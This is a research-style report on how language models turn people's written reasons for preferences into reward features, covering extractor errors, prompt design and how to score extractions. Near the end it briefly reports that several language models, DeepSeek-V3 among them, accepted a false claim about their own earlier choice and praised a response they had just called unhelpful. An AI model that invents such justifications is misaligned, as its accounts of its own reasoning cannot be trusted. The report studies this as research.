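# How reliably language models turn people's written reasons into reward features, and how to measure it

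## How a written reason becomes part of a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an engineer trains an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, by scoring what it does and adjusting it until it scores higher. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Writing a good one by hand is hard, so many systems learn the rule from people, often by asking someone which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In a few systems, the person also explains why in a sentence or two, called the *written reason*. A language model converts this text into properties that a reward function can value or penalise, and the learning algorithm uses them alongside the person's choice. The language model and its prompt together are called the *extractor*.

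### Features, weights and choices between pairs

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) writes it as r = θ·φ for a self-driving car. φ is a list of *features*, which are measurable properties of the behaviour, and θ holds one *reward weight* for each feature. The car had seven features, including its speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. A weight's sign determines whether more of the feature counts as good or bad, and its size determines how much the feature matters.

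In an invented example, the reward function for a robot in a corridor gives a weight of +2 to its distance from the nearest person in metres and −1 to its speed in metres per second. Passing someone at 1.5 metres and 1 metre per second scores 2, while passing at 0.5 metres and 2 metres per second scores −1.

The people whose preferences matter can rarely state such weights, but they can usually say which of two passes they liked better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up learning from such choices to deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and needed three to five seconds for a typical answer. The reward function was itself a neural network, with no hand-made features at all. To connect rewards with choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

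P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward over clip A. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Similarly, the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the gap between their total rewards. If the rewards are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. The two corridor passes above are three points apart, so the slower and wider one has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward function until these predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

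### Why a choice leaves its cause open

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and many reward functions can account for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every pair shown to the person has a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward function based on redness fits these choices as well as one based on size, so the arm may later reach for a small red box instead of a large blue one.

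Researchers call this *causal confusion*: the system comes to depend on something that merely accompanied the real cause. (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the name "reward confusion" for the case where it happens while a system is learning a reward.)

More comparisons don't always solve this problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons per task, which a program labelled using a known true reward. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward's test accuracy was 92.8%, but the robot trained on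 it succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

The feeding failure arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every training run. In those runs, the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth tracked the true reward about as well as the distance did. The learned reward used the signed difference, so it scores a spoon that travels past the mouth and behind the patient's head higher than one that delivers food. Test pairs from the same kind of run contained the same correlation, so they could not reveal the mistake. As one remedy, Tien and colleagues propose asking people, where possible, which features are causal and which are spurious.

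### What asking why adds

Basu and colleagues had already done something similar. After each comparison, they asked the person to pick, from a menu of seven features, the one most responsible for the preference. That pick can add up to 2.8 bits of information to the one bit from the choice. In simulations with 20 different "true" drivers, the system converged on the right weights faster when it got both answers.

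Their model of how people answer is also useful for thinking about written reasons. It assumes that a person tends to name the feature for which the weight multiplied by the difference between the two clips is largest. A reason therefore depends on the pair of clips as well as the person. Somebody who cares mostly about distance to people will still answer "speed" if both robots kept the same distance but one moved much faster. So if a person doesn't mention a feature, that is only weak evidence that they don't care about it.

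Reasons picked from a menu need no further interpretation, but the menu forces people to think in the designer's categories and also suggests those categories to them. Free text avoids both problems, but a language model then has to do the interpreting that people do themselves when they choose from a menu.

Hwang and colleagues provide the clearest test of how much a correct reason helps. In their simulator, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and colour always matches size during training. They then swapped the colours. For the picking task, a reward trained on comparisons alone ranked 54% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly, or 60% when it was also trained on a second task. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised this to 82% with their best method, but only 62% with a cruder one, so the benefit depends on how the reason is used. Their method turns the whole sentence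 into a vector and uses that as a direction in the reward model's internal space, with no extraction step. A program supplied every reason, so each one was correct by construction. With real people and a real extractor, some of the reasons that reach the reward model will be wrong.

### Splitting feedback into sentiment and target

Researchers were splitting free text into pieces and fitting reward weights to them before today's extractors existed. For *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (preprint 2020, AAAI 2021), Sumers, Ho and colleagues recruited 208 people and paired them up for a game. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. A teacher, who could see the values, typed whatever feedback they liked after each round.

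Sumers and colleagues split each piece of feedback in two. The first part is its *sentiment*, here a single number for how positive or negative the wording is. The second is its *target features*, a list with one entry per feature that marks what the feedback is about. Write ζ for the sentiment, f for the target features and w for the teacher's reward weights. Then:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

The sentiment ζ should equal the sum of the weights w of the targeted features f, plus random noise with variance σ². The system gets ζ and f from the text, so solving for w is a linear regression.

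One message from the game shows the arithmetic. A teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", which got a sentiment of +13 with blue squares as the only target. Before any feedback the system's estimate for each weight was 0, with a variance of 25, and the noise variance was ½. A single message therefore moves the weight for blue squares from 0 to about 12.7. (No object in the game was worth more than 10, so the estimate overshoots. The +13 is only a rough measure of tone.)

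Finding the target is harder than finding the tone because the target depends on the kind of feedback. In *evaluative* feedback, such as "Not a good move", the person judges what the learner just did, and the target is every feature of the objects the learner collected in that round. In *imperative* feedback, the person says what the learner should have done. For example, the target of "Top left would have been better" is the objects in that corner. In *descriptive* feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", the person names the features directly.

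Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. People explaining a choice between two clips presumably make descriptive remarks much more often, since they are asked for a property. Some will still write "it was just better", which is evaluative and identifies no feature.

The sentiment scores came from VADER, a ready-made tool for social media text. A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled messages, distinguished the three kinds of feedback. Simple pattern matching then found the features, using synonyms such as "magenta" for pink. None of these steps used a large language model. This approach was enough for a game with three colours and three shapes, where players used predictable words, but it would be of little use for interpreting a remark that a robot "cut it a bit fine".

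The team also built a second version that inferred more than the text stated. If a teacher wrote just "pink circles", without a judgement, the system treated it as praise. It also lowered the weights of features the teacher hadn't mentioned. With live human teachers, the literal version reached 34.7% of the maximum score and the second version 42.8%, close to the 44.3% that human learners reached. Inferring more than a text states can evidently improve results, which makes it harder to justify requiring an extractor to report only what a person literally wrote.

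### PREDILECT and the robot in the corridor

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) used GPT-4 to read the text. In its simulation, Pepper, a humanoid robot, has to get past three people in a corridor to reach a star. Twenty crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each watched 20 pairs of videos. They were told to imagine themselves as the people in the corridor, and to judge both their own comfort and how well the robot did its job. After each choice, they were asked to explain their preference in a text box, which they could leave empty if they were unsure. When they had a preference, they wrote something 61% of the time.

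Holk and colleagues did not mention any features in the text box question because they did not want to steer people. Instead, they gave GPT-4 a list of three features: distance to goal, distance to human, and speed.

The prompt first explains that a robot is moving along a corridor with people in it, trying to reach the star, and that a user has chosen one of two alternatives and is explaining the choice. It then asks which of the three features mattered most and inserts the user's text. The answer should have one line for each relevant feature, giving the feature's name, a sentiment and a value. Sentiment is positive if the user thought the robot behaved well with respect to that feature and negative if not. Value, which this report calls *magnitude*, is high or low according to the level of the feature. Finally, the prompt tells the model to leave out irrelevant features.

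One participant explained a choice by writing that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 returned two triples:

- distance to human, positive, high
- speed, positive, low

The shapes game had no third slot because a yellow circle is either there or not, so praise settles the sign of its weight. Speed comes in degrees, and "good with respect to speed" could mean fast or slow. The direction therefore depends on both the positive-or-negative slot and the high-or-low slot. Positive with low means that slower is better, and so does negative with high. The other two combinations favour a faster robot.

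Next, a search routine finds the stretch of the preferred clip where each feature was highest or lowest. An extra term in the training loss then pushes the reward for that stretch up or down.

### Four ways to get the reason wrong

The extractor can fail at this step in four ways. The made-up outputs below all start from the participant's text about the slower pace. The second row is written as if the participant had added six words at the end.

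| Error | Text | Faulty output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | As written | Adds: distance to goal, positive, low | The participant neither stated nor implied anything about the goal |
| Over-attribution | As written, plus "on its way to the star" | Adds: distance to goal, positive, low | The participant mentioned the star only in passing, to say where the robot was heading |
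| Misreading | As written | Speed, positive, high | Right feature, wrong level |
| Omission | As written | Distance to human, positive, high, and nothing else | The slower pace is missing |

The first two rows contain the same faulty triple, so distinguishing an invented reason from an over-attribution requires reading the participant's text and using some judgement about what they meant. This triple might come from the prompt's opening sentence, which describes the robot's task and mentions the goal whether or not the participant does. Holk and colleagues found that when GPT-4 departed from what participants had written, its output mostly still agreed with that description.

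One wrong slot reverses the direction of the preference, but a second can restore it. In one published example, another participant wrote that the robot stayed further away from things and "moved at a slower pace", nearly the same words as before, and this time GPT-4 returned speed, negative, high. Taken literally, the triple means that the robot went fast and should not have, which is hardly what the participant reported about the video they had just picked. It still favours slower driving. The harm is subtler, because the search routine will now mark the fastest stretch of the preferred clip as bad, when it should have marked the slowest as good.

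The published output for the first text arguably has an omission, because the participant wrote "human/wall" and the output leaves out the wall. GPT-4 could hardly have reported it, because the list has no feature for distance to walls. Whoever wrote the list caused that omission, and a better language model would not fix it.

The four errors also differ in how much harm they do. After an omission, the system loses some information and has only the ambiguous preference to learn from for that feature. Holk and colleagues worry more about invented features, and they are probably right to. They put these at 11.54% when they compared GPT-4 with a human labeller. If the extractor adds the goal to a text about distance and pace, the reward model receives a training signal for approaching the star, attributed to a participant who never mentioned it.

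## Choosing what the extractor sees and what it must return

The designers' feature list caused the omission of the wall in the corridor example, and many other errors also start with the design. The designers decide in advance what the extractor sees besides the written reason and what form its answer takes. Both decisions affect which mistakes are possible and which ones people can detect.

### Masks, and what a zero means

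PREDILECT's triples record a feature, a sentiment and a magnitude. A *relevance mask* is simpler. It has a 1 for each feature the text is about and a 0 for every other feature. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used masks for a flight-booking task with eight features: price, number of stops, longest stop, arrival time before a meeting, and four airlines. The texts came from an older dataset of people describing their flight preferences in their own words. GPT-4 received a description and the full list of features, and returned a 1 or 0 for each feature.

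One person wrote "more stops good, but long length of stops bad". The correct mask has a 1 for both stop features, but so does the mask for someone with the opposite tastes. A mask doesn't record whether a person likes or dislikes a feature, so it can't be wrong about that, but the reward model has to learn it from somewhere else, such as the person's choices between flights.

The zeros matter because Peng and colleagues use them to make extra training data, assuming that a feature the person didn't mention played no part in the choice. Suppose someone prefers flight A to flight B and mentions only the price and the number of stops. A program swaps the two flights' arrival times and adds the new pair to the data, with A still the winner. It can do the same for every combination of the six unmentioned features, so one answer produces up to 63 new pairs (2⁶ − 1). If one of those six was a reason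 GPT-4 missed, 32 of the 63 pairs swap that feature and still label A the winner. An omission can therefore add false data, whereas in PREDILECT it only loses information.

Even a perfect mask doesn't make the assumption safe, because people may still care about a feature they leave out, as Basu and colleagues' model implies. Peng and colleagues partly allow for this by swapping only the values that occur in the pair being compared, which treats a feature as irrelevant to that choice but not to every choice. Across 20 reward functions, their method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone to reach an accurate reward. But it combined the masks with direct questions about single features, so we can't tell much from this result about how good GPT-4's masks were.

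### A shift and a confidence for every feature

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask the language model for more in *QuickLAP*. Their system learns from a driver who corrects a simulated car by turning the wheel and speaking at the same time. Speech recognition transcribes the driver's words, so they are not strictly a written reason. The reward function has up to six features: distance to cones, to puddles and to other cars, position in the lane, staying on the road, and speed. Two calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, interpret the transcript.

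The first call returns a relevance mask, which marks each relevant feature with a 1. The second returns two numbers per feature, a *shift*, which is how much the reward weight should change, and a *confidence* between 0 and 1. Ideally, "Stay away!" next to a cone and a puddle produces a 1 for both, with cautious shifts and moderate confidence. "Stay away from cones" should produce a 1 for cones only, with a large shift and high confidence. The higher a feature's confidence, the more the learning rule relies on the words rather than the steering.

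The extra numbers seem to make the learned weights more accurate. In simulated driving, with six phrases and four road scenes, the average error in the weights was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.37 with steering and the mask, and 0.21 with the full output (0 would be perfect). In a simulated robot-arm task, adding only the mask to physical corrections barely reduced the error, from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full output reduced it to 0.044. A mask can only determine which parts of a physical correction count, so it presumably can't do much when the correction itself is misleading.

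The shift makes the extractor harder to check. A human annotator can say whether "Steer clear of the cone" is about cones, but not whether the right shift is 3 or 4, because the sentence doesn't contain a number. The confidence has a similar problem, and Abi Nader and colleagues state that they assume it is reasonably well calibrated.

Their published prompts also contradict themselves about direction. In the mathematics, a shift can be positive or negative, but the second prompt limits it to between 0 and 6 and then asks for an "absolute change with direction". GPT-4o therefore can't lower a weight without leaving the permitted range. This probably did little harm in their experiments, because they defined every feature so that more of it is better. The speed feature, for example, measures how close the car is to a target speed. But a driver who says "you needn't swing so wide round the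 puddles" wants a lower weight, and no feature can express a preference for driving well below the target speed. In the corridor, people could reasonably want a faster or slower robot, so the answer needs an explicit slot for direction.

### An axis instead of a list

Hwang and colleagues do without named features. A ready-made language encoder, which their training leaves unchanged, turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ of the same length, and the clip's reward is φ·θ. The part of φ that lies along the reason is

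φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and the reward from this part is

φ∥·θ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖²

Training pushes this part of the reward to account for the person's choice, and discourages the rest of the reward from doing so.

Because ψ appears twice in the numerator, replacing it with −ψ changes nothing. The sentence therefore identifies an axis, and the person's choice helps determine which end of it is better. The method doesn't have a sentiment field that a model could fill in wrongly or a list from which a designer could omit the wall.

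The disadvantage is that nobody can read the result. If a participant mentions the star in passing, those words also influence ψ, but an annotator can't identify the star as an over-attribution from a long row of numbers. Even a text that gives no reason, such as "It was just better", produces an axis, and training then fits the choice along it. A designer would have to filter out such texts beforehand.

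Hwang and colleagues give two versions of their method, which differ in what they assume about everything the person left out. The stricter version pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both clips, as if the stated reason were the complete reason. They recommend it where a few recurring reasons explain most choices. The looser version only requires the stated reason to outweigh the rest, and it seems the safer choice when people write in their own words.

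### Getting features without reading free text

A designer can also avoid interpretation by having people mark the features themselves. Peng and colleagues tried this with mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. They split 36 crowdworkers into three groups of twelve. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also compared them feature by feature, and the third described in words which features mattered to the choice.

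The second group found the task more challenging than the first (p = 0.02) and took longer (p = 0.03). The third group did not differ significantly from the first on either measure (p = 0.43 and p = 0.41). Judging every feature evidently takes effort, while writing a short description may take very little, although groups of twelve are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Participants worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, so they could look up which features mattered. People who have to work out their own tastes might find both tasks harder.

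Another approach is to derive features from the options that people compared. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a 2025 paper by Movva and colleagues, does this for chatbot responses. Their method learns features on which the two responses in a pair differ, then estimates which of them predict people's choices. This can find features that no designer would have listed. But a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them. For example, if the larger boxes in a set are always the same colour, the method can't show whether people chose them for their size or their colour.

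Preference Feature Preservation, a 2025 method for training chatbots, uses a language model to infer the features behind a choice from the two responses and the record of which one people preferred. This looks more like reason extraction, but there is no written reason for the model to be faithful to. The inferred features can be wrong about the person, but they can't be invented reasons or omissions in the sense used here, and good results with this method are not evidence that a model reads written reasons accurately. An extractor for written reasons can behave the same way if it sees both clips and the choice, because it can infer a plausible reason from them and mostly ignore the text.

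### What the extractor sees besides the text

The extractor needs some context, because without it, it's unclear what "stay away" refers to or which clip "it was slower" describes. A designer can provide a description of the task, the robot's current behaviour, or the person's own correction or choice. QuickLAP provides a lot of context. Its first prompt lists every feature with its definition, exactly how much the driver's steering changed it, and the direction of the change in words. The second prompt adds the current reward weights.

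Abi Nader and colleagues tested GPT-4o without this context, giving it the driver's words but neither the feature changes nor the current weights. They report significantly higher errors in the learned weights than with the full system, because the model could not resolve vague commands such as "Careful!". They compare the two in charts for the driving and robot-arm simulations but give no exact numbers in the text. The test removed the feature changes and the weights together, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o needed both.

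Their results for individual phrases indicate that the full system needs little text. The error averaged 0.17 over the four road scenes with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 with "Be careful", which is still far below the 0.51 for steering alone. In the version that used only the mask, five of the six phrases, including "Steer clear of the cone" and "Watch out for that thing", produced the same error to four decimal places. GPT-4o apparently returned the same masks whether or not the driver named the cone.

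This is a good result for a system that has to learn quickly from a startled driver, but it also shows that the extractor can name a feature the driver never mentioned. "AHH!" doesn't state a reason, so any specific feature in the output must come from the context. The driving simulation made such guesses unusually safe. The simulated driver cared strongly about avoiding cones and intervened only when the car came too close to one, so the context always indicated the right feature. None of the six driving phrases gave a reason that conflicted with the situation. If a driver swerves near a cone and says "I need the left lane for my exit", the stated reason has nothing to do with the cone, but an extractor that also sees the distance to the cone jump may well report cones anyway.

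The first QuickLAP prompt is meant to prevent this. It instructs GPT-4o to return only features relevant to the driver's explanation, and warns that a feature can be irrelevant even if its value changed a lot. But it ends by asking how relevant each feature is to the *intervention*. The answers can differ, because the cone may be the reason for the swerve even if the driver didn't mention it. Anyone who reuses the prompt can avoid this mismatch by asking only about relevance to the explanation.

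A sensible compromise is to give the extractor what it needs to understand the words and withhold measurements, such as each robot's speed, that would let it work out a reason by itself. A list of the objects in the scene helps a lot. When one participant in QuickLAP's user study pronounced "cone" as "coin", the system could resolve it because there was a cone on the road and no coin. The extractor also has to know which clip the person preferred to tell what "it" refers to in their reason.

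If some texts remain too vague, a second call can include the measurements and ask the model what the person probably meant, with each addition marked as coming from context. The learning algorithm can then give these additions less weight, and an evaluator can score them separately. QuickLAP makes two calls, which take 0.4 to 1.5 seconds each, but both include the feature changes.

### Fixed lists, "other", "none" and quotations

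With a fixed list, every answer corresponds to something the reward function can measure, and two labellers are easy to compare. But the model can't correctly record a reason that isn't on the list. It can leave out the wall, which is an omission, or record it as distance to human, which is a misreading. With an open list, the model names the features itself and can report the wall. But it may also return "pace", "speed" and "slowness" for three people who meant the same thing, and the reward function can't use a named feature until someone writes code to measure it.

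A fixed list with an "other" option avoids most of this trouble. The "other" entries don't train the reward, but designers can use them to see which features the list is missing. QuickLAP has no such option, so the extractor would have to assign a remark about a cyclist, for example, to one of the six features or drop it.

The extractor also needs a way to return "none" for texts that contain a judgement but no reason. QuickLAP's prompts require a value for every feature, so such a text has to be recorded as a row of zeros, which can mean something else to the algorithm that receives it. Under Peng and colleagues' rule, it would mean that none of the eight flight features mattered. The program would then exchange all eight, turning flight A into flight B and B into A, but the first flight would still be labelled the winner. The resulting training pair would reverse the person's choice. An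 explicit "none" lets the program skip the exchange and distinguishes a text without reasons from a failed call.

Finally, the designer can require the extractor to quote the words that support each feature, which neither QuickLAP prompt does. A program can easily check whether the quoted words occur in the text. If the model invents a reason, it has no supporting words to quote, so it has to drop the feature, make up a quotation that the program will reject, or quote unrelated words that a human reader will notice. The requirement still allows implied reasons, since "cut it a bit fine" supports distance to human without naming it. However, it doesn't prevent over-attribution, since "on its way to the star" is a genuine quotation, and it doesn't stop a model from quoting "slower pace" and marking the speed as high.

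A quotation rule is compatible with Sumers and colleagues' finding that inferring more than a text states can improve learning, provided the learning algorithm makes those inferences after a literal extraction. For example, the algorithm can lower the weights of unmentioned features, and the designers can then adjust or remove that rule without running the extractor again.

### A specification for the corridor

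For the corridor robot, these choices lead to a prompt along the following lines.

- The extractor receives the participant's text, the information that it explains why they preferred one of two clips, and a list of what is in the scene: a robot, three people, walls and a star. It receives no measured speeds or distances, and no statement of what the robot is supposed to achieve.
- The listed features are distance to human, speed and distance to goal. Each has a one-line definition that includes what "high" means.
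- For every feature that the participant gives as a reason, the extractor returns the clip the remark is about, the feature, the sentiment, the magnitude and the exact supporting words.
- Words that only say where or when something happened don't count as a reason. Neither does anything that would merely be sensible for a robot in a corridor.
- Reasons that match no listed feature go under "other", with their supporting words. If the text contains no reason, the whole answer is "none".

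PREDILECT's triples don't record which clip a reason refers to. This information is useful because people can explain a choice by criticising the alternative, and PREDILECT searches for the relevant stretch only in the clip they preferred. The first text below was published in the corridor study, and the other three are invented.

| Text | Clip | Feature | Sentiment | Magnitude | Supporting words |
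|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace" | Preferred | Distance to human | Positive | High | "less close to hitting a human" |
| | Preferred | Other: distance to wall | Positive | High | "less close to hitting a human/wall" |
| | Preferred | Speed | Positive | Low | "moved at a slower pace" |
| "The other one rushed past people" | Rejected | Speed | Negative | High | "rushed past people" |
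| "It took its time on its way to the star" | Preferred | Speed | Positive | Low | "took its time" |
| "It was just better" | – | None | – | – | – |

The second text is more ambiguous than it looks in the table. "Rushed past people" could also be a complaint about distance, and two careful annotators might disagree about whether to add distance.

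## Deciding what counts as the correct reading

To mark an extractor's output right or wrong, an evaluator has to compare it with a *reference label*. Nearly everyone would give "moved at a slower pace" the same label, but for vaguer texts the label depends on whose reading the evaluator treats as correct, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four references for one sentence

Suppose a participant in the corridor study chooses a clip in which the robot drives more slowly, keeps further away from people and finishes closer to the star than in the other clip. The participant writes, "It was calmer around the people."

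| Reference | Question behind it | Label for this text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | What do the words literally mean? | Other: calm behaviour near people |
| Reader's inference | What does an outside reader think the writer meant? | Speed, positive, low |
| Writer's meaning | What does the writer confirm when asked? | Distance to human, positive, high |
| Cause | What made the writer choose this clip? | Distance to goal, positive, low |

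In this case the participant explains afterwards that "calmer" meant giving people room. But they chose the clip because of the robot's progress, and would have picked the other one if its robot had finished closer to the star.

An extractor that returns "speed, positive, low" is correct if the standard is what a reader would infer. It goes too far if the standard is the wording, and if the standard is what the writer meant, it adds a false reason and omits a real one. An extractor that returns "distance to goal, positive, low" is right about the cause, but it is a worse extractor because nothing in the sentence supports that answer, which must therefore be a guess.

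The extractor receives only the text and some context, so it seems fair to expect it to find what a careful reader could infer from the same material. The reader's inference is therefore the natural reference for scoring it, provided that written rules set how far the reader may go beyond the wording. PREDILECT's figure of 11.54% for invented features relies on a reference of this kind, from a single labeller. The writer's meaning and the cause are still worth measuring where possible, because they show how much is lost before extraction. But scoring the extractor directly against the cause also penalises it for the writer's mistakes.

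### How well readers recover what a writer meant

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from the 123 people in the United States who wrote them. The writers marked the emotions each of their posts expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

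The table compares each group's majority vote with the authors' labels. *Precision* is the share of the group's labels that the author also gave, *recall* is the share of the author's labels that the group found, and F1 combines the two. All three scores are averages over the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
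| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For an average emotion, then, about six in ten of the readers' labels did not match the author's own. The models found more of the authors' emotions than the human readers did, and were no less precise. This is a problem when human labels are the reference, because an extractor that disagrees with them could be closer to what the writer meant.

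These figures are probably too pessimistic for written reasons. The list of emotions contains near-synonyms such as joy and excitement, while the corridor has three features that are easy to tell apart. More than half of the posts included images. The people who wrote the posts were addressing an online audience, whereas someone in a preference study answers a direct question about why they chose a clip. Some of the writers' labels also look doubtful, such as "neutral" for posts with obvious emotional cues.

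The pattern across posts seems more likely to carry over. Readers matched the author almost perfectly where the wording was explicit, as when a joyful post contained the word "happy" or a grateful one "thank you". They did badly where the text offered few cues, as when one author introduced a pet dove by its name and species, with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. "Moved at a slower pace" is explicit, while "calmer around the people" is closer to the dove post, so most of the gap between writers and readers will probably come from vague texts.

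Agreement among readers doesn't show that they understood the writer. Li and colleagues found that the language models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, yet still missed half of the writers' emotions. Readers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, He and Schonlau (2021) estimated that a statistical model's errors in coding survey answers were about as strongly correlated with a human coder's errors as two human coders' errors were with each other. Their models were older classifiers, but nothing suggests that large language models are free of the problem.

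### When the stated reason was not the cause

Even a writer who confirms a reading may be wrong about what drove the choice. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences between the pairs, and nobody gave position as a reason.

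In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

Wu repeated the trick with the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Of these 200 swaps, participants objected to 18, or 9%. The other 182 texts divided as follows:

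- 69 matched the content of the response the person had originally chosen.
- 42 matched the content of the swapped-in response.
- 71 were too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

In one of the 42 troubling texts, a participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information". A perfect extractor would report accuracy as the reason for their choice, even though they had chosen the other answer. Justifications written after unnoticed swaps did not differ from ordinary ones in length or timing, so those measures would not flag them.

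But the 9% makes the result look bleaker than it is. Among the 111 unnoticed texts that were specific enough to trace, 62% still described the response the person had really chosen. Language models sorted the texts into these groups, with manual checks, so the exact split is a little uncertain. The test was also harsh, because participants saw only one response while they wrote, under a false heading. A preference study should therefore keep both clips on the page, with the chosen one clearly marked, until the person has finished writing.

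There is also good evidence that people often know why they chose something. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch that varied on nine attributes. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 after excluding participants who relied on a single attribute.

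These results are better than most earlier ones, which typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70 according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. Morris and colleagues argue that much of the older work wrongly assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, when only 40% of their own participants did. They also paid outside observers to work out each person's weights from that person's choices. The observers were less accurate than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

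The stocking and home results do not really conflict. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to report, while the homes differed in size, traffic and other attributes. Corridor clips are more like the homes when they differ clearly in speed or distance, and more like the stockings when they are nearly identical. However, participants in these studies rated a list of attributes on a scale, and someone who can do that accurately may still leave out half of the attributes when writing one sentence.

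### Why a reason can matter even if it wasn't the cause

Some philosophers think psychologists have drawn too strong a conclusion from such experiments. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and ‘Real’ Reasons*, argues that psychologists confuse the considerations people act on with other things that influence them. People often report those considerations correctly, he says, while having little idea why they count them as reasons. Suppose a participant prefers a robot that keeps its distance because a trolley once hit them, but they have forgotten the accident. "It kept its distance" still correctly reports the consideration they acted on.

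A stated reason can also be evidence of what a person would endorse on reflection, which may be more useful for a reward function than what caused the choice. For example, if people tend to choose whichever clip is on the right of the screen, their choices contain a bias that no designer wants a robot to learn. Their written reasons will leave it out, since hardly anyone thinks position is a good reason to choose a clip.

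This defence has limits, as the Lucifer example shows. The participant presumably values accuracy, and a system could correctly learn that from their reason. But they attributed accuracy to a response with factual errors, so the system would be wrong to treat that response as an example of it. PREDILECT could make this mistake because it uses the reason to pick out part of the preferred clip. Endorsement therefore gives more support for using a reason as evidence of what someone values in general than for tying it to a particular clip.

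### Simulated people with known weights

An evaluator knows exactly why a simulated person chose a clip. A program assigns the reward weights, uses them to choose a clip, and calculates how much each feature contributed. The slower, wider pass in the corridor beat the other by three points, two from the extra metre of distance and one from the lower speed. The program can then produce a sentence such as "It kept further from people and drove more slowly", and the calculation gives the correct labels.

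Testing with artificial choosers, whose true reward is known, is a good way to catch a prompt that gets directions backwards. It also lets designers compare the learned reward with the true one, which they can't do for real people. Morris and colleagues used artificial choosers to check that their fitting method recovered known weights before they applied it to people. Anyone who wants to estimate the causes of real participants' choices should run the same check.

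The sentences are unrealistically clean because the program writes them from the weights. Their wording, meaning and cause always match, while real texts are hard to score because these can differ. Every feature mentioned is a reason, so a model has no chance to mistake a passing mention for one. The sentences also contain no typing errors or vague comments such as "Good response. I like it".

An evaluator can make the texts messier, for example by adding a passing mention of the star or a complaint about the rejected clip. The reference stays exact because the program tracks which parts are reasons. If a language model rewrites the sentences to sound more natural, it may add or drop a reason, so somebody has to check a sample against the originals.

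It is riskier to have a language model simulate the whole person, choosing a clip and then explaining the choice. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, but the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 praised a response that it had called "unhelpful and repetitive" one turn earlier. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore no more certain to match that choice than a person's would be.

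Some real preferences don't fit the simulation. Peng and colleagues, who also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, acknowledge that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the size, colour or bounciness of balls. That person has no feature weights for a program to copy, so if they write "I just like football", the correct output is "none".

### Reasons that a chatbot may have written

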